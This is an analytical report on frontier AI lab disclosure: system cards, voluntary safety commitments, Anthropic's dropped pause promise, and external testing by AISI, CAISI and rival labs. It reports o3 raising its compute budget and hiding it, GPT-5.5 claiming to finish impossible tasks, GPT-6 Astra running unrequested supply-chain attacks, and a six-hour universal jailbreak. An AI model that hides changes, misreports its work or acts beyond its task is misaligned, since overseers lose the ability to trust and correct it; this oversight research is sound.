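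The software collected about 102,000 results and grouped them into 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric. Of these combinations, 96.5% lacked at least one of the basic settings needed to repeat the test. The two settings most often missing were the maximum answer length and the "temperature", which controls how random the answers are. Both the developer and an outsider had published results for 180 pairs of model and benchmark. For these pairs, the developers gave none of the basic settings, while the outsiders gave 16.6% of them on average. In 94 of the 181 cases where several organisations reported the same metric, their scores differed by more than the study's 5% limit.

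Most of these results come from general benchmarks, not tests of dangerous capabilities, and the software may have missed settings reported deep in a long PDF. Even so, the comparison between developers and outsiders is worrying because readers depend mainly on developers for results on a new model.

### One test from the GPT-6 Astra card

OpenAI hired four private firms to look for jailbreaks in GPT-6 Astra and reported that they found none that met its criteria. STREAM does not cover red-teaming, but a reader needs much the same information to check a red-teaming result.

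| What a reader needs | What OpenAI published | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The model with its safeguards on | Given, at least in outline |
| Elicitation | Human testers and automated methods; the firms could see which layer had blocked an attack | Partly given |
| Sample size | No number of testers, hours or attempts | Missing |
| Human baseline | None needed, because people were doing the attacking | Does not apply |
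| Threshold | Two conditions that a jailbreak had to meet, but no amount of failed effort that would count as a pass | Partly given |
| Unreported results | No list of attacks that fell short of the conditions | Missing |

The two missing items matter most because they would show how thorough the search was and whether the safeguards held easily or barely. OpenAI published the number of attacks in Gray Swan's test in the same card, so it had no general rule against giving such figures.

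### Late and missing cards

Labs have also released models before publishing any card. Three cases from 2025 are well known:

- **Gemini 2.5 Pro.** On 9 April 2025 Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, reported that Google had released the model without the document, apparently breaking promises to the US government and at international summits. The report that Reed and colleagues assessed came out on 27 June.
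- **GPT-4.1.** OpenAI released this model in April 2025 without a technical safety report, according to the Longterm Wiki.
- **Grok 4.** On 17 July 2025 Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, reported that xAI had released it without a system card. The company did publish a card for Grok 4.1 that November.

xAI's record in 2026 is uneven. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), dated 7 April, covers malicious use, loss of control, weapons, cybersecurity and manipulation. The company, now also called SpaceXAI, then launched Grok 4.5 on 9 July without a card, according to Park (2026), in *SpaceXAI Ships Grok 4.5 at $2/$6*. A card was online by 17 July, but in it xAI describes the primary purpose as detailing the model's capabilities, whereas the April card set out to assess safety. The news site Forkast complained that the next model had no card either.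 xAI has published one for Grok 4.6, so it may have come late, or Forkast may have overlooked it.

OpenAI published its system card for GPT-6 Astra on time, but it may have released an earlier model that year without one. *OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro Released Without Safety Evaluations, Raising Alarm* (gentic.news, 2026) reports that GPT-5.4 Pro, the most powerful version of GPT-5.4, came out on 5 March with no card. This is weak evidence, because the article is an AI-generated summary of a single forum post.

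Google's cards can be short because it puts some of the evidence elsewhere. In its late-2025 card for Gemini 3 Pro, Google states that the model reached none of the company's critical capability levels (Samadi, 2026, *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims*). Readers have to open a separate report to find out how Google defined and tested those levels. Google has continued to publish cards, and Free Systems' *Model Cards*, a collection of trading cards based on labs' documents, includes Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.8 Flash.

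Researchers can still study a system card published after a model's release, but customers are already using the model by then. Delay is more serious when a company lets anyone download the model's weights, because the company cannot take them back if the card reveals a problem.

### Models used inside the company

Even a card published on launch day may come months after a lab's own staff began using the model. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025, updated 2026) names Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 as models that labs appear to have used internally before release. Staff may also use a different version from the one released to the public. According to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026), companies often use "helpful-only" models, which comply with any request, for research and development. A card's figures on how often the public product refuses requests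 don't measure how those versions behave.

Labs do disclose some facts about internal use. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's statement that staff widely used Claude Mythos Preview late in its development. Anthropic also set aside 24 hours to test the model's alignment before making it widely available inside the company. OpenAI has disclosed that its researchers used Codex to monitor and debug the training of new Codex models.

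Charnock and colleagues want labs to go further and publish four things first:

- which worrying behaviours they monitor, and how they plan to respond to them
- how the abilities of internal models differ from those of public ones
- what safeguards they use internally
- what share of changes to their training systems a human expert reviews, and how.

The review rate would be especially useful. A model that helps to train its successor could damage it, by accident or on purpose, and the rate gives some idea of whether anyone would notice.

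System cards are a poor place for information about internal use because labs publish them only when they release a model. Charnock and colleagues recommend a separate report every 90 days, or sooner if internal use changes significantly. Some models may never get a card because labs may never release them. Of the 20 researchers who gave a clear answer on this question in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), half expected labs to keep models capable of AI research internal, and a fifth expected a public release.

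California requires large developers to send the state a summary of the risks from internal use of their models every three months. The summaries are confidential and don't have to include the underlying test data, and the law provides no independent way to verify them.

### Security, trade secrets and convenience

Labs have a good case for withholding some details. Publishing a test question about making a pathogen, along with its answer, could help an attacker. A full account of how testers got past a filter would show criminals where to start, and an untrustworthy model could use a description of the lab's monitoring to evade it. Publishing test questions also risks spoiling the test, because later models may learn the answers in training.

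These arguments apply to particular details but rarely to a whole test. Labs can black out the dangerous part of a sample question and print the rest, as OpenAI has done. They can usually publish the number of questions or the experts' average score without helping anyone build a weapon.

The second reason labs leave out details is to protect trade secrets. Describing exactly where a lab uses AI in its training process would help rivals learn from its methods, and revealing how it divides its computing power might expose a new model long before launch. Charnock and colleagues add that news of a big shift towards internal research could push competitors to speed up their own.

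Labs may also leave things out for convenience. A good card takes work from engineers, safety staff and communications teams, often shortly before a launch, and some results are embarrassing. Charnock and colleagues warn that pressure to publish might even discourage a lab from examining its own practices too closely, since it would then have to disclose what it found.

An outsider often can't tell why a lab left something out, because security, trade secrecy and reputation could all explain the same gap. Suppose a lab omits a list of weaknesses that staff found in its internal monitoring. Publishing the list might help an attacker, reveal valuable engineering and make the company look careless. An outsider would have to read the list to judge whether publishing it would be dangerous.

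Sometimes the possible reasons for an omission can be narrowed down. The expert scores missing from Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro were neither dangerous nor secret, since Reed and colleagues took them from published research, which leaves convenience or oversight. It is hard to see how the number of hours worked by the four firms that tested GPT-6 Astra would help an attacker, and in 2025 OpenAI published the hours spent testing its biology safeguards. The firms' hours could have been left out because of a confidentiality clause in their contracts or for convenience, but the card doesn't make clear which. Security is a more believable reason for withholding the attacks that nearly worked, because someone might improve them.

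When details are too dangerous to publish, McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the lab give them to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and include a statement from that body in the card. When Reed and colleagues scored the three reports, they were willing to count a withheld detail as reported if the lab cited security as its reason and a third party had vouched for it.

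## What have the labs promised, and have they kept their promises?

Whether a lab should have published more depends partly on what it promised. Since 2023 the leading labs have made three sets of promises at the request of governments, and most have also written their own safety frameworks. These are all voluntary commitments, meaning public promises that no law required. Whether a court could enforce them is a separate legal question.

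### The promises

| Promise | Date | Who made it | Central duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments | July 2023 | Seven companies, later 16 | Test models, protect them and report publicly on them |
| Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments | May 2024 | 16 organisations at first | Publish a safety framework, and hold back models whose risks the company cannot control |
| Safety frameworks | From September 2023 | Each lab for itself | Match safeguards to a model's abilities |
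| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | September 2026 | Six companies | Set up internal controls and have outsiders audit them |

The Biden administration announced the first set on 21 July 2023. The signatories were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to ANSI's *Leading AI Companies Sign U.S. Government Commitment on Safety, Security, and Trust* (2023). Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined that September, and Apple in July 2024. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, summarise the eight commitments, under which companies would:

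- red-team their models, using both staff and outsiders, for dangers such as biological weapons and cyberattacks
- share information about risks, and about attempts to defeat safeguards, with governments and other companies
- protect the weights of unreleased models from thieves, including thieves on the staff
- reward outsiders who report faults
- develop ways to mark or identify AI-generated sound and images
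- report publicly on their models' abilities, limitations, suitable uses and safety tests
- research the risks to society, including bias and loss of privacy
- use AI on problems such as climate change and cancer, and help the public understand it.

The model-specific commitments in the July version covered only models more powerful than any then on the market. A company some way behind GPT-4 could sign it and take on very few obligations for its next release. The September version, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), covers any model more powerful than the company's own best. The companies intended the commitments to last until regulations dealt with "substantially the same issues". That wording leaves it unclear whether a state law such as California's would count.

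At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 organisations made a more demanding promise. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) lists the first seven companies to sign at the White House, along with IBM and xAI. The others were Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France, Zhipu.ai from China, Samsung Electronics and Naver from South Korea, and the Technology Innovation Institute and G42 from the United Arab Emirates. Each agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025. The law firm Freshfields explains that the framework had to state at what point the company would consider a risk intolerable and how it would stay below that point. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* quotes the commitment to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if safeguards could not keep the risk that low. Each company would set its own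 thresholds, consulting governments and others.

Anthropic already had a framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar ones within months. These policies contain the labs' most specific promises, including capability thresholds for biology, cyberattacks and AI research. These promises are also the easiest to change, since a lab can rewrite its own policy at any time.

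On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six executives signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the term the administration now prefers to "artificial intelligence". The executives were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Microsoft and Amazon, which had both accepted the 2023 and Seoul commitments, did not sign, although Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting.

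The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of the text. Each company agreed to:

- monitor its models' abilities and behaviour during training and use, and ensure that they "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways"
- give an internal team the power to check that these controls work and to have problems fixed
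- have an independent external auditor or evaluator assess the controls
- appoint an independent committee of its board to oversee all this and receive the reports.

The duty about hacking seems to be a response to the summer's incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic. The audit is also new. In 2023 the companies promised that outsiders would attack their models, whereas an auditor under the Accord checks whether the company's own monitoring works. But the auditor reports to the board, and none of the four duties requires a company to publish the findings or hold back a model that does badly. The Accord, which Trump called "morally binding", also sets no common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out.

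It is too early to judge whether the companies have kept this promise. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies met administration officials on 3 December and agreed dates. By 31 December 2026 each company should have an internal team and an external auditor, and should have announced how it will put the controls in place. Minimum standards for the controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies "will aim" to have the board committees meet by the same day. Outsiders can check whether the companies meet these dates, which is an improvement on 2023. The order is odd, though, because the auditors are due a month before the standards they would presumably apply.

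### Scoring the commitments of 2023

Wang and colleagues made the first full attempt to check whether companies had kept their 2023 commitments. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken from the original wording. The commitment to protect model weights, for instance, became three indicators: whether the company has cybersecurity measures for its weights, whether it has a programme to detect insider threats, and whether it limits which staff can access the weights.

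Two of the researchers then independently scored all 16 companies. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, or 75.6%, and the whole team settled the rest. Much of the disagreement came from vague commitments. For example, it is hard to answer yes or no when asked whether a company is "advancing privacy".

The companies scored 53% on average. The seven that signed in July 2023 averaged 69.0%, and the eight that signed in September averaged 44.6%. OpenAI scored highest with 83.3%, followed by Anthropic with 80.0% and Google with 76.7%. Apple, which had signed only months before the scoring, scored lowest with 13.3%.

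The researchers suspect that the first group scored higher because its members already worked in ways that fitted the commitments. The gap between the two groups therefore doesn't show that the first group tried harder to keep its word. All 16 companies, for example, got the point for reporting their models' capabilities, which any company selling a model would want to do. Measuring the effect of the promise would require knowing what the companies would have done without it.

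The scores also depend on what companies chose to publish. The researchers counted only documents that the companies themselves had released by the end of 2024, and gave a zero where they found nothing. But only the commitment on public reporting was a promise to publish, so on most of the other indicators a company could keep its promise in private and still score zero.

This matters most for model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 companies scored zero. (The body of the paper gives 22.9%, but the individual scores it reports fit only the lower figure.) A company might guard its weights well and say nothing about how, to avoid helping thieves. A low score is therefore weak evidence of bad security, but much better evidence that outsiders can't tell whether most companies kept the promise. Some disclosure must be possible, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each satisfied two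 of the three indicators.

A company breaks the commitment on public reporting simply by staying silent. Even OpenAI, the top scorer, missed two of the commitment's seven indicators, because the researchers didn't find adequate reporting of its flagship model's limitations or suitable uses.

Some of the scores are too generous. Four of the 30 indicators concern marking AI-generated sound and images, and companies that made no such models often got the points automatically. Several companies scored 36.7% overall, or 11 indicators. If four of those were automatic, a company satisfied only 7 of the other 26, or 27%. The researchers also gave credit for any constructive step, even if the company did something else that worked against it. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting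 some abuse.

The study's evidence ends before the best-known apparent breach of these commitments, Google's release of Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card in spring 2025.

### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index*, published in July 2026, is a more recent and much harsher assessment. It assesses nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, safety frameworks and governance. Seven outside reviewers gave the grades.

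| Company | Overall grade | Overall score | Grade for safety framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B- |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | C- |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | D- |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F |

Reviewers chose how much weight to give each indicator within an area, and not every reviewer graded every area. The institute averaged their grades for each area and then averaged the six areas. Small differences in the final scores therefore mean little. OpenAI fell from C+ in the previous edition to C, but its score of 2.28 is only 0.02 points short of a C+. The gap between Anthropic and xAI is too large for differences in how reviewers graded to explain.

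The institute has long campaigned for strong action against catastrophic risks from AI, and several of the reviewers share its concerns, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*. Its views have also shaped the indicators. One is whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it would be safe. Another is whether the company answered the institute's own survey, which four of the nine did not. A reader who thinks the danger is exaggerated could reasonably discount these indicators, and perhaps the whole "existential safety" area, in which no company got more than a D+.

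OpenAI could score 83% in one study and get a C in the other partly because the studies used different standards. Wang and colleagues gave a point for minimum evidence that a company had done what it promised, while the index's reviewers judged whether a company's practices were good enough for the risks. A company could keep every promise it made in 2023 and still get a poor grade, because those promises required fairly little.

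Like Wang and colleagues, the institute relied mainly on public information and had to assume that official reports were true. It stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, before the Hugging Face attack and the Accord.

The index is most useful for checking the Seoul promise, since that was a promise to publish something. More than a year after the deadline, the institute found no published framework from Z.ai, which had signed in Seoul as Zhipu.ai, and urged Mistral to publish a full one. It also found that xAI's procedures did not connect a breach of its thresholds to a decision about releasing the model. If that is right, xAI's published framework lacks the connection that the Seoul promise was mainly about.

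Mistral told Axios that the index penalises companies that release their models' weights, because their customers choose the safety controls. That is a reasonable objection to some of the tests, such as how often a model refuses harmful requests. But it doesn't excuse the lack of a full framework, which Mistral promised in Seoul and could publish whether or not it releases its weights.

### What happened to the promise to pause

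The institute says that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or abandoned promises to stop on their own if their models approached a dangerous level. The change is clearest at Anthropic.

Anthropic's original policy set out "AI Safety Levels", each with stricter safeguards than the last. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Anthropic's statement that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the company's progress outran its ability to follow the safety procedures. This duty applied regardless of what rivals were doing, although Anthropic kept the right to revise the policy.

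Version 3.0, which Anthropic published on 24 February 2026, no longer contains that commitment. Semafor reported that month, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

| | Original policy | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| If safeguards fall behind the model's abilities | Pause training until they catch up | No pause if Anthropic lacks a significant lead |
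| Safeguards for more dangerous models | Anthropic must have them, whatever others do | One list that Anthropic will follow regardless, and a more ambitious one for the whole industry |
| Status of future safety plans | Requirements for training and launching models | Besides the first list, public goals that are "nonbinding but publicly-declared" |

When Anthropic announced the change (Anthropic, 2026), it also promised to publish a risk report every three to six months and to get outside review of the reports in some circumstances. It published the first report with the new policy and another in August, roughly the promised pace. In February it said its models did not yet require the outside review, though it was running trials.

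OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 already lets the company lower the safeguards it requires if another developer releases a model with High or Critical abilities and without comparable protection. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change publicly, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

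These conditions make OpenAI's clause narrower than Anthropic's. It depends on what a rival has released rather than on how close the competition is, and OpenAI would break its own policy by using it quietly. The reasoning behind it is also sound for one kind of danger. If criminals can already get help with a cyberattack from an unprotected model, blocking the same request on another model prevents less harm than it once did.

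It works less well for harm that a model causes by itself. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the strength of another company's safeguards made no difference to the damage. Another problem is that if several labs adopt the same clause, each could reduce its safeguards to slightly above those of the most careless developer without breaking its promise.

OpenAI's other promise was to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified suitable safeguards. It arguably kept that promise when it paused some work on GPT-6 Astra in August 2026, but outsiders can't tell how much of Astra's development stopped or for how long.

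Anthropic's change is harder to reconcile with its commitment in Seoul to hold back any model whose risks it could not keep below its own threshold. That commitment, at least as Freshfields and Infosecurity Magazine describe it, has no exception for close competition. A lab commits to very little if its threshold moves with the competition, though Anthropic could argue that a risk becomes more tolerable when rivals are about to create it anyway.

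### Anthropic's reasons and its critics

Anthropic gave three connected reasons for dropping the commitment. First, its thresholds had proved ambiguous, because models passed the quick tests for dangerous biology while slower studies gave unclear results. Second, the US government had turned towards competitiveness and was unlikely to impose the same rules on everyone. Third, the strictest safeguards might be impossible for a company to build alone. Anthropic cited a report by RAND, a research organisation, which found that security able to stop the most capable states is "currently not possible". Anthropic could have written easier requirements for the higher levels, but thought this would go against the policy's purpose.

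Test results can be ambiguous, as Anthropic found with Claude Opus 4.6, but a commitment to pause could still work. Anthropic had dealt with unclear results before by assuming the worst and adding safeguards. It could in principle pause on the same basis, although stopping all training over an inconclusive test would cost far more than adding a filter. The ambiguity is a good argument against an automatic pause, but a weaker one against any commitment to pause.

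The argument that some safeguards are impossible is incomplete in a similar way. Under the original policy, Anthropic would stop if it could not build the safeguards in time. To reject that answer, Anthropic has to show that stopping alone would do little good. That may be true if rivals are only months behind and less careful, because the dangerous model would arrive anyway and a more cautious company would have lost its influence. It is less convincing for accidents, since a rival's recklessness does not make Anthropic's own models safer. Short pauses are also possible without an agreement. OpenAI stopped some training for two weeks in the summer and shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September, while its competitors carried on.

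Critics objected mainly to the loss of a fixed limit. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi wrote that Anthropic was giving up on hard commitments and would instead release models whenever it found its own arguments reasonable. But he credited the company with dropping the commitment openly, and with not doing so right before a launch the commitment would have blocked.

*Responsible Scaling Policy v3* is a defence from inside Anthropic that gives its author's personal views. The author says that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, and that the text had always warned that the company might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. The author accepts that people could easily have got the impression that Anthropic had firmly promised to pause even if other developers did not, and that Anthropic was responsible for this. A commenter replying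 on the forum LessWrong wrote that Anthropic employees had told them more than a dozen times that the policy was binding, and that they should hold the company to it.

The defence is probably right that Anthropic broke no written term by revising the policy, if the warning was there from the start. The commenter's account is one person's memory of private conversations, but the defence includes a partial concession of the point. If the account is accurate, employees described a stronger promise than the company had made, and some people relied on it. A clause that allows revision also does little to answer the complaint that Anthropic weakened the promise as it came closer to the point where the promise would have been hard to keep.

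The critics' case is also uncertain, because nobody knows whether Anthropic would have kept the old promise. It changed the promise before reaching the levels at which it expected the requirements to become unworkable. If it would have abandoned the promise at that point anyway, the critics lost little reassurance. But employees and outsiders can cite a written promise, even a fragile one, when they object, and the company has to explain itself when it backs out, as Anthropic did at length in February.

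By July 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had both endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive had said he would support a pause. The Future of Life Institute points out that these offers apply only if well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stop at the same time on terms that everyone can verify. None of the three companies has offered to pause first or defined what would start or end a pause and who would decide. Anthropic and OpenAI have since promised to let evaluators work inside their companies, which might help with verification.

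Even an agreement among American labs could be legally risky. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) warns that the Accord's regular meetings to set common standards may raise antitrust concerns. Plaintiffs have already filed antitrust suits against AI companies for allegedly coordinating to slow development.

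## Who outside the labs tests the models?

Several outside organisations now test most major OpenAI and Anthropic models before release, roughly as both companies promised in 2023. The value of their findings depends on who pays the testers, which version of the model they get, how long they have it and whether they may publish. The lab is usually free to release the model regardless of what the testers find.

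| Tester | Who pays | Who chooses the tester | Usual access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paid contractors, such as the four firms that attacked GPT-6 Astra | The lab | The lab | The model before release, sometimes with a view of its defences | The lab summarises the work in its system card |
| Nonprofits and research groups, such as METR and SecureBio | Donors, or the lab when it commissions the work | The lab | The model before release, for days or weeks | Often their own report, sometimes under confidentiality terms |
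| Government institutes, such as the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US centre, CAISI | Taxpayers | The lab and the government, by agreement | The model before release, often with a version that refuses less | AISI publishes; CAISI has stopped |
| Rival labs | Each lab pays its own staff | The labs, by agreement | Released models, with some filters off | Yes, after exchanging results |
| Independent researchers and public trackers | Grants, employers or customers | Nobody: they choose themselves | The public product | Yes, but the lab's terms may forbid the testing |

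Testers hired by a lab can still report results that reflect badly on it, though doing so may lose them the next contract. In 2025, OpenAI commissioned Apollo Research to test its o3 model. Apollo found that o3 raised its own computing budget from 100 units to 500 and hid the change, according to The Decoder's *Safety assessments show that OpenAI's o3 is probably the company's riskiest AI*. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) includes Apollo's finding that GPT-5.5 claimed to have finished an impossible programming task in 29% of samples, up from 7% for GPT-5.4.

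The need for access creates a similar pressure even when the lab doesn't pay the tester. A nonprofit or government institute needs the lab's consent to see the next model early, so it also has a reason to stay on good terms with the lab. Independent researchers don't need consent, but they can't start testing until the model is available to the public.

### GPT-5.5 and the six-hour jailbreak

AISI tested GPT-5.5 before OpenAI launched it in April 2026. OpenAI gave the institute a version close to the one it planned to launch and another that refused fewer cybersecurity requests.

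The institute found GPT-5.5 very capable. The model completed 90.5% of individual expert-level tasks at least once in five attempts, compared with 71.4% for GPT-5.4, although the margins of error overlap. It also completed a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network in one of ten attempts. The institute estimated that this attack would take an expert 20 hours. The network had no active defenders, and the model failed in a simulation of an industrial control system.

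These abilities made the safeguards important, because OpenAI intended to sell GPT-5.5 to the general public. OpenAI gave the institute a set of malicious cybersecurity requests that the product was supposed to refuse. In six hours of work, the institute's experts developed a universal jailbreak that produced prohibited material for every request, including in longer tasks where the model worked as an agent.

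OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but the version it gave the institute had a configuration problem, so the institute could not check whether the final safeguards worked. OpenAI launched the model without that check. The institute's own publication gives the same account, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

OpenAI also had evidence from separate campaigns with outside red-teamers. It reports that the final configuration blocked every serious cybersecurity jailbreak that those campaigns had found and verified. This is useful, but blocking a known attack doesn't show that a new one would fail, and the institute had needed only six hours to find a new one. OpenAI's statement also covers only jailbreaks from its own campaigns. OpenAI may well have tried the institute's jailbreak on the final version too, but the card doesn't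 include the result.

Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) argued that the public had only OpenAI's word that the model was safe to release, and that a company with no duty to listen to its testers should not make the final decision. The article did not claim that GPT-5.5 was dangerous, and it acknowledged that OpenAI also monitors requests and bans suspicious accounts.

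The episode supports his main point. AISI had the expertise, access and freedom to publish, but it could not make OpenAI wait for a working copy and a second round of attacks. In 2025, the institute had repeatedly attacked OpenAI's biology safeguards while the company strengthened them, which worked because OpenAI chose to continue. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group judged the cybersecurity safeguards sufficient, and the company did not need anyone else's agreement.

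A government institute with a veto would need legal authority and enough staff to avoid delaying harmless products, and labs might volunteer less information to a body that could block a launch. A weaker rule would require a lab either to wait for the outside check or to announce that it had launched without one. OpenAI did announce that it had launched without the check, and readers of the system card could spot the problem only because of that announcement.

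OpenAI later searched harder for such attacks itself. For GPT-5.6 that summer, it reported spending more than 700,000 GPU-hours on automated searches for universal jailbreaks. This should make a repeat less likely, but OpenAI was still testing its own product.

### What AISI added on GPT-6 Astra

In OpenAI's test based on the Hugging Face breach, GPT-6 Astra never strayed from its task, while GPT-5.6 Sol strayed about half the time. Readers of OpenAI's account alone would have concluded that the newer model was much better at staying within its limits.

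On 28 September 2026, AISI published the results of a test in which a pre-release version of Astra completed a supply-chain attack, which reaches a victim by tampering with software the victim relies on. Nobody had asked for the attack, and its targets were outside the task. Astra did this in 29.2% of runs and Sol in 6.3%, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026).

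The test was a simulation with OpenAI's cybersecurity classifiers off, so 29.2% is not the rate a customer would see. But OpenAI's figure of zero also came from a simulation without the usual cybersecurity safeguards, so their absence can't explain the difference between the two tests. Astra may have recognised the trap in only one of them. Skill could also explain part of the gap between the models, because the rates count completed attacks, and Sol may have tried more often than it succeeded.

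Both results can be accurate. Together they suggest that Astra had learned to avoid one kind of unauthorised attack but not every kind. Customers learned this from AISI 25 days after the rollout began.

### Voluntary review in the United States

The US centre began as the AI Safety Institute. In August 2024 it signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to major new models before and after release. The Trump administration renamed it CAISI in June 2025 but kept most of its work, including evaluations and voluntary agreements with companies, as FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* reported. In October 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

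The centre had the same two kinds of access to GPT-5.5 as its British counterpart. According to OpenAI's card, the centre found that the model beat earlier GPT models on a set of hacking challenges, but its experts saw only a marginal improvement over GPT-5.3-Codex when they probed the model themselves. The agreements are voluntary, so the company still decides whether to fix a problem and whether to do so before release.

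Executive Order 14409 (2026) added a second voluntary route, through which some frontier developers may give the government limited access to a model for a short period before release so that officials can assess national security and cybersecurity risks. BBB National Programs' *Voluntary Review Is Not the Same Thing as AI Accountability* (2026) points out that such a review lets the two sides exchange information, whereas accountability usually also requires standards, transparency and a way to check a company's conduct against its promises. The organisation has its own alternative to promote, independent self-regulation by industry, but the distinction is sound.

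The government has not published the standards either. It announced on 3 August that the framework was final but did not release the document, the metrics or a start date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). The framework was still secret in September (CBS News, 2026, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). Outsiders therefore can't tell what a model has to do to pass, or whether passing means anything. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects to accepting AI's important outputs on "institutional faith rather than verifiable evidence".

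The review may be less voluntary than the order suggests. On 12 June 2026, soon after the order, the government took export control action over the cybersecurity implications of Anthropic's latest models. Later that month, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. A company that knows officials can restrict its exports has a strong reason to cooperate. But this pressure depends on what officials want in each case, and companies and the public have no published rule to judge it by.

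CAISI gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca*, an Associated Press story in Independent en Español. The centre hired a director in April and dismissed that person within days. The replacement resigned after a few months, and the centre has had no permanent leader since. It has also stopped publishing its research, and in August members of Congress began asking why.

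The administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. Critics fear that political staff could soften or suppress unwelcome findings to please the industry. Supporters think the centre could gain influence and money. Both could happen, and outsiders would have trouble detecting any interference if the findings aren't published.

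Some of the centre's work still reaches the public through a partner. Scale AI, a private company, worked with the centre to develop DualChem, a 600-question chemistry test, and ran it on about 30 models. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that models usually answered even when they recognised that a question could serve a harmful purpose. Scale keeps the questions private so that developers can't train their models on them.

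### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

In June and early July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own alignment and safety tests on each other's models. Both published their results on 27 August. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. All six models were already public. Each company relaxed some of the filters around its models so the tests could run.

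*Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's half of the exercise. Anthropic mainly used a Claude-based agent that played the user in thousands of simulated conversations, starting from 250 written scenarios. A Claude model then graded the conversations, usually with the tested model's identity withheld.

Overall, Anthropic found that o3 and o4-mini behaved as well as its own models or better. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 did worse, especially on misuse. When the operator's instructions encouraged it, they often gave detailed help with tasks such as planning an attack on a sporting event, and a direct request was usually enough. All the models except o3 showed some sycophancy, or excessive agreement and praise. In long conversations, some eventually encouraged users who seemed delusional.

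OpenAI (2025) found that both Claude models were good at following a developer's instructions when a user tried to override them, but were easier to jailbreak than o3 and o4-mini. In its tests of factual accuracy, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the time, while o3 and o4-mini answered more often and made more things up.

Each company therefore published results that flattered its competitor on some points, which makes the exercise more credible than an ordinary comparison by one lab. It also gave each company ideas for tests it had not thought of. But the scores are poor material for a ranking, and both companies said so:

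- Anthropic used a text-based format for tools that it had designed for Claude. GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors with it in about 6% of all conversations.
- OpenAI used some attacks that its red-teamers had developed against OpenAI's own models, so Claude had an advantage.
- Anthropic could not use tests that rely on a model's private reasoning, and it left out OpenAI's o3-pro because its tools did not support that model well.

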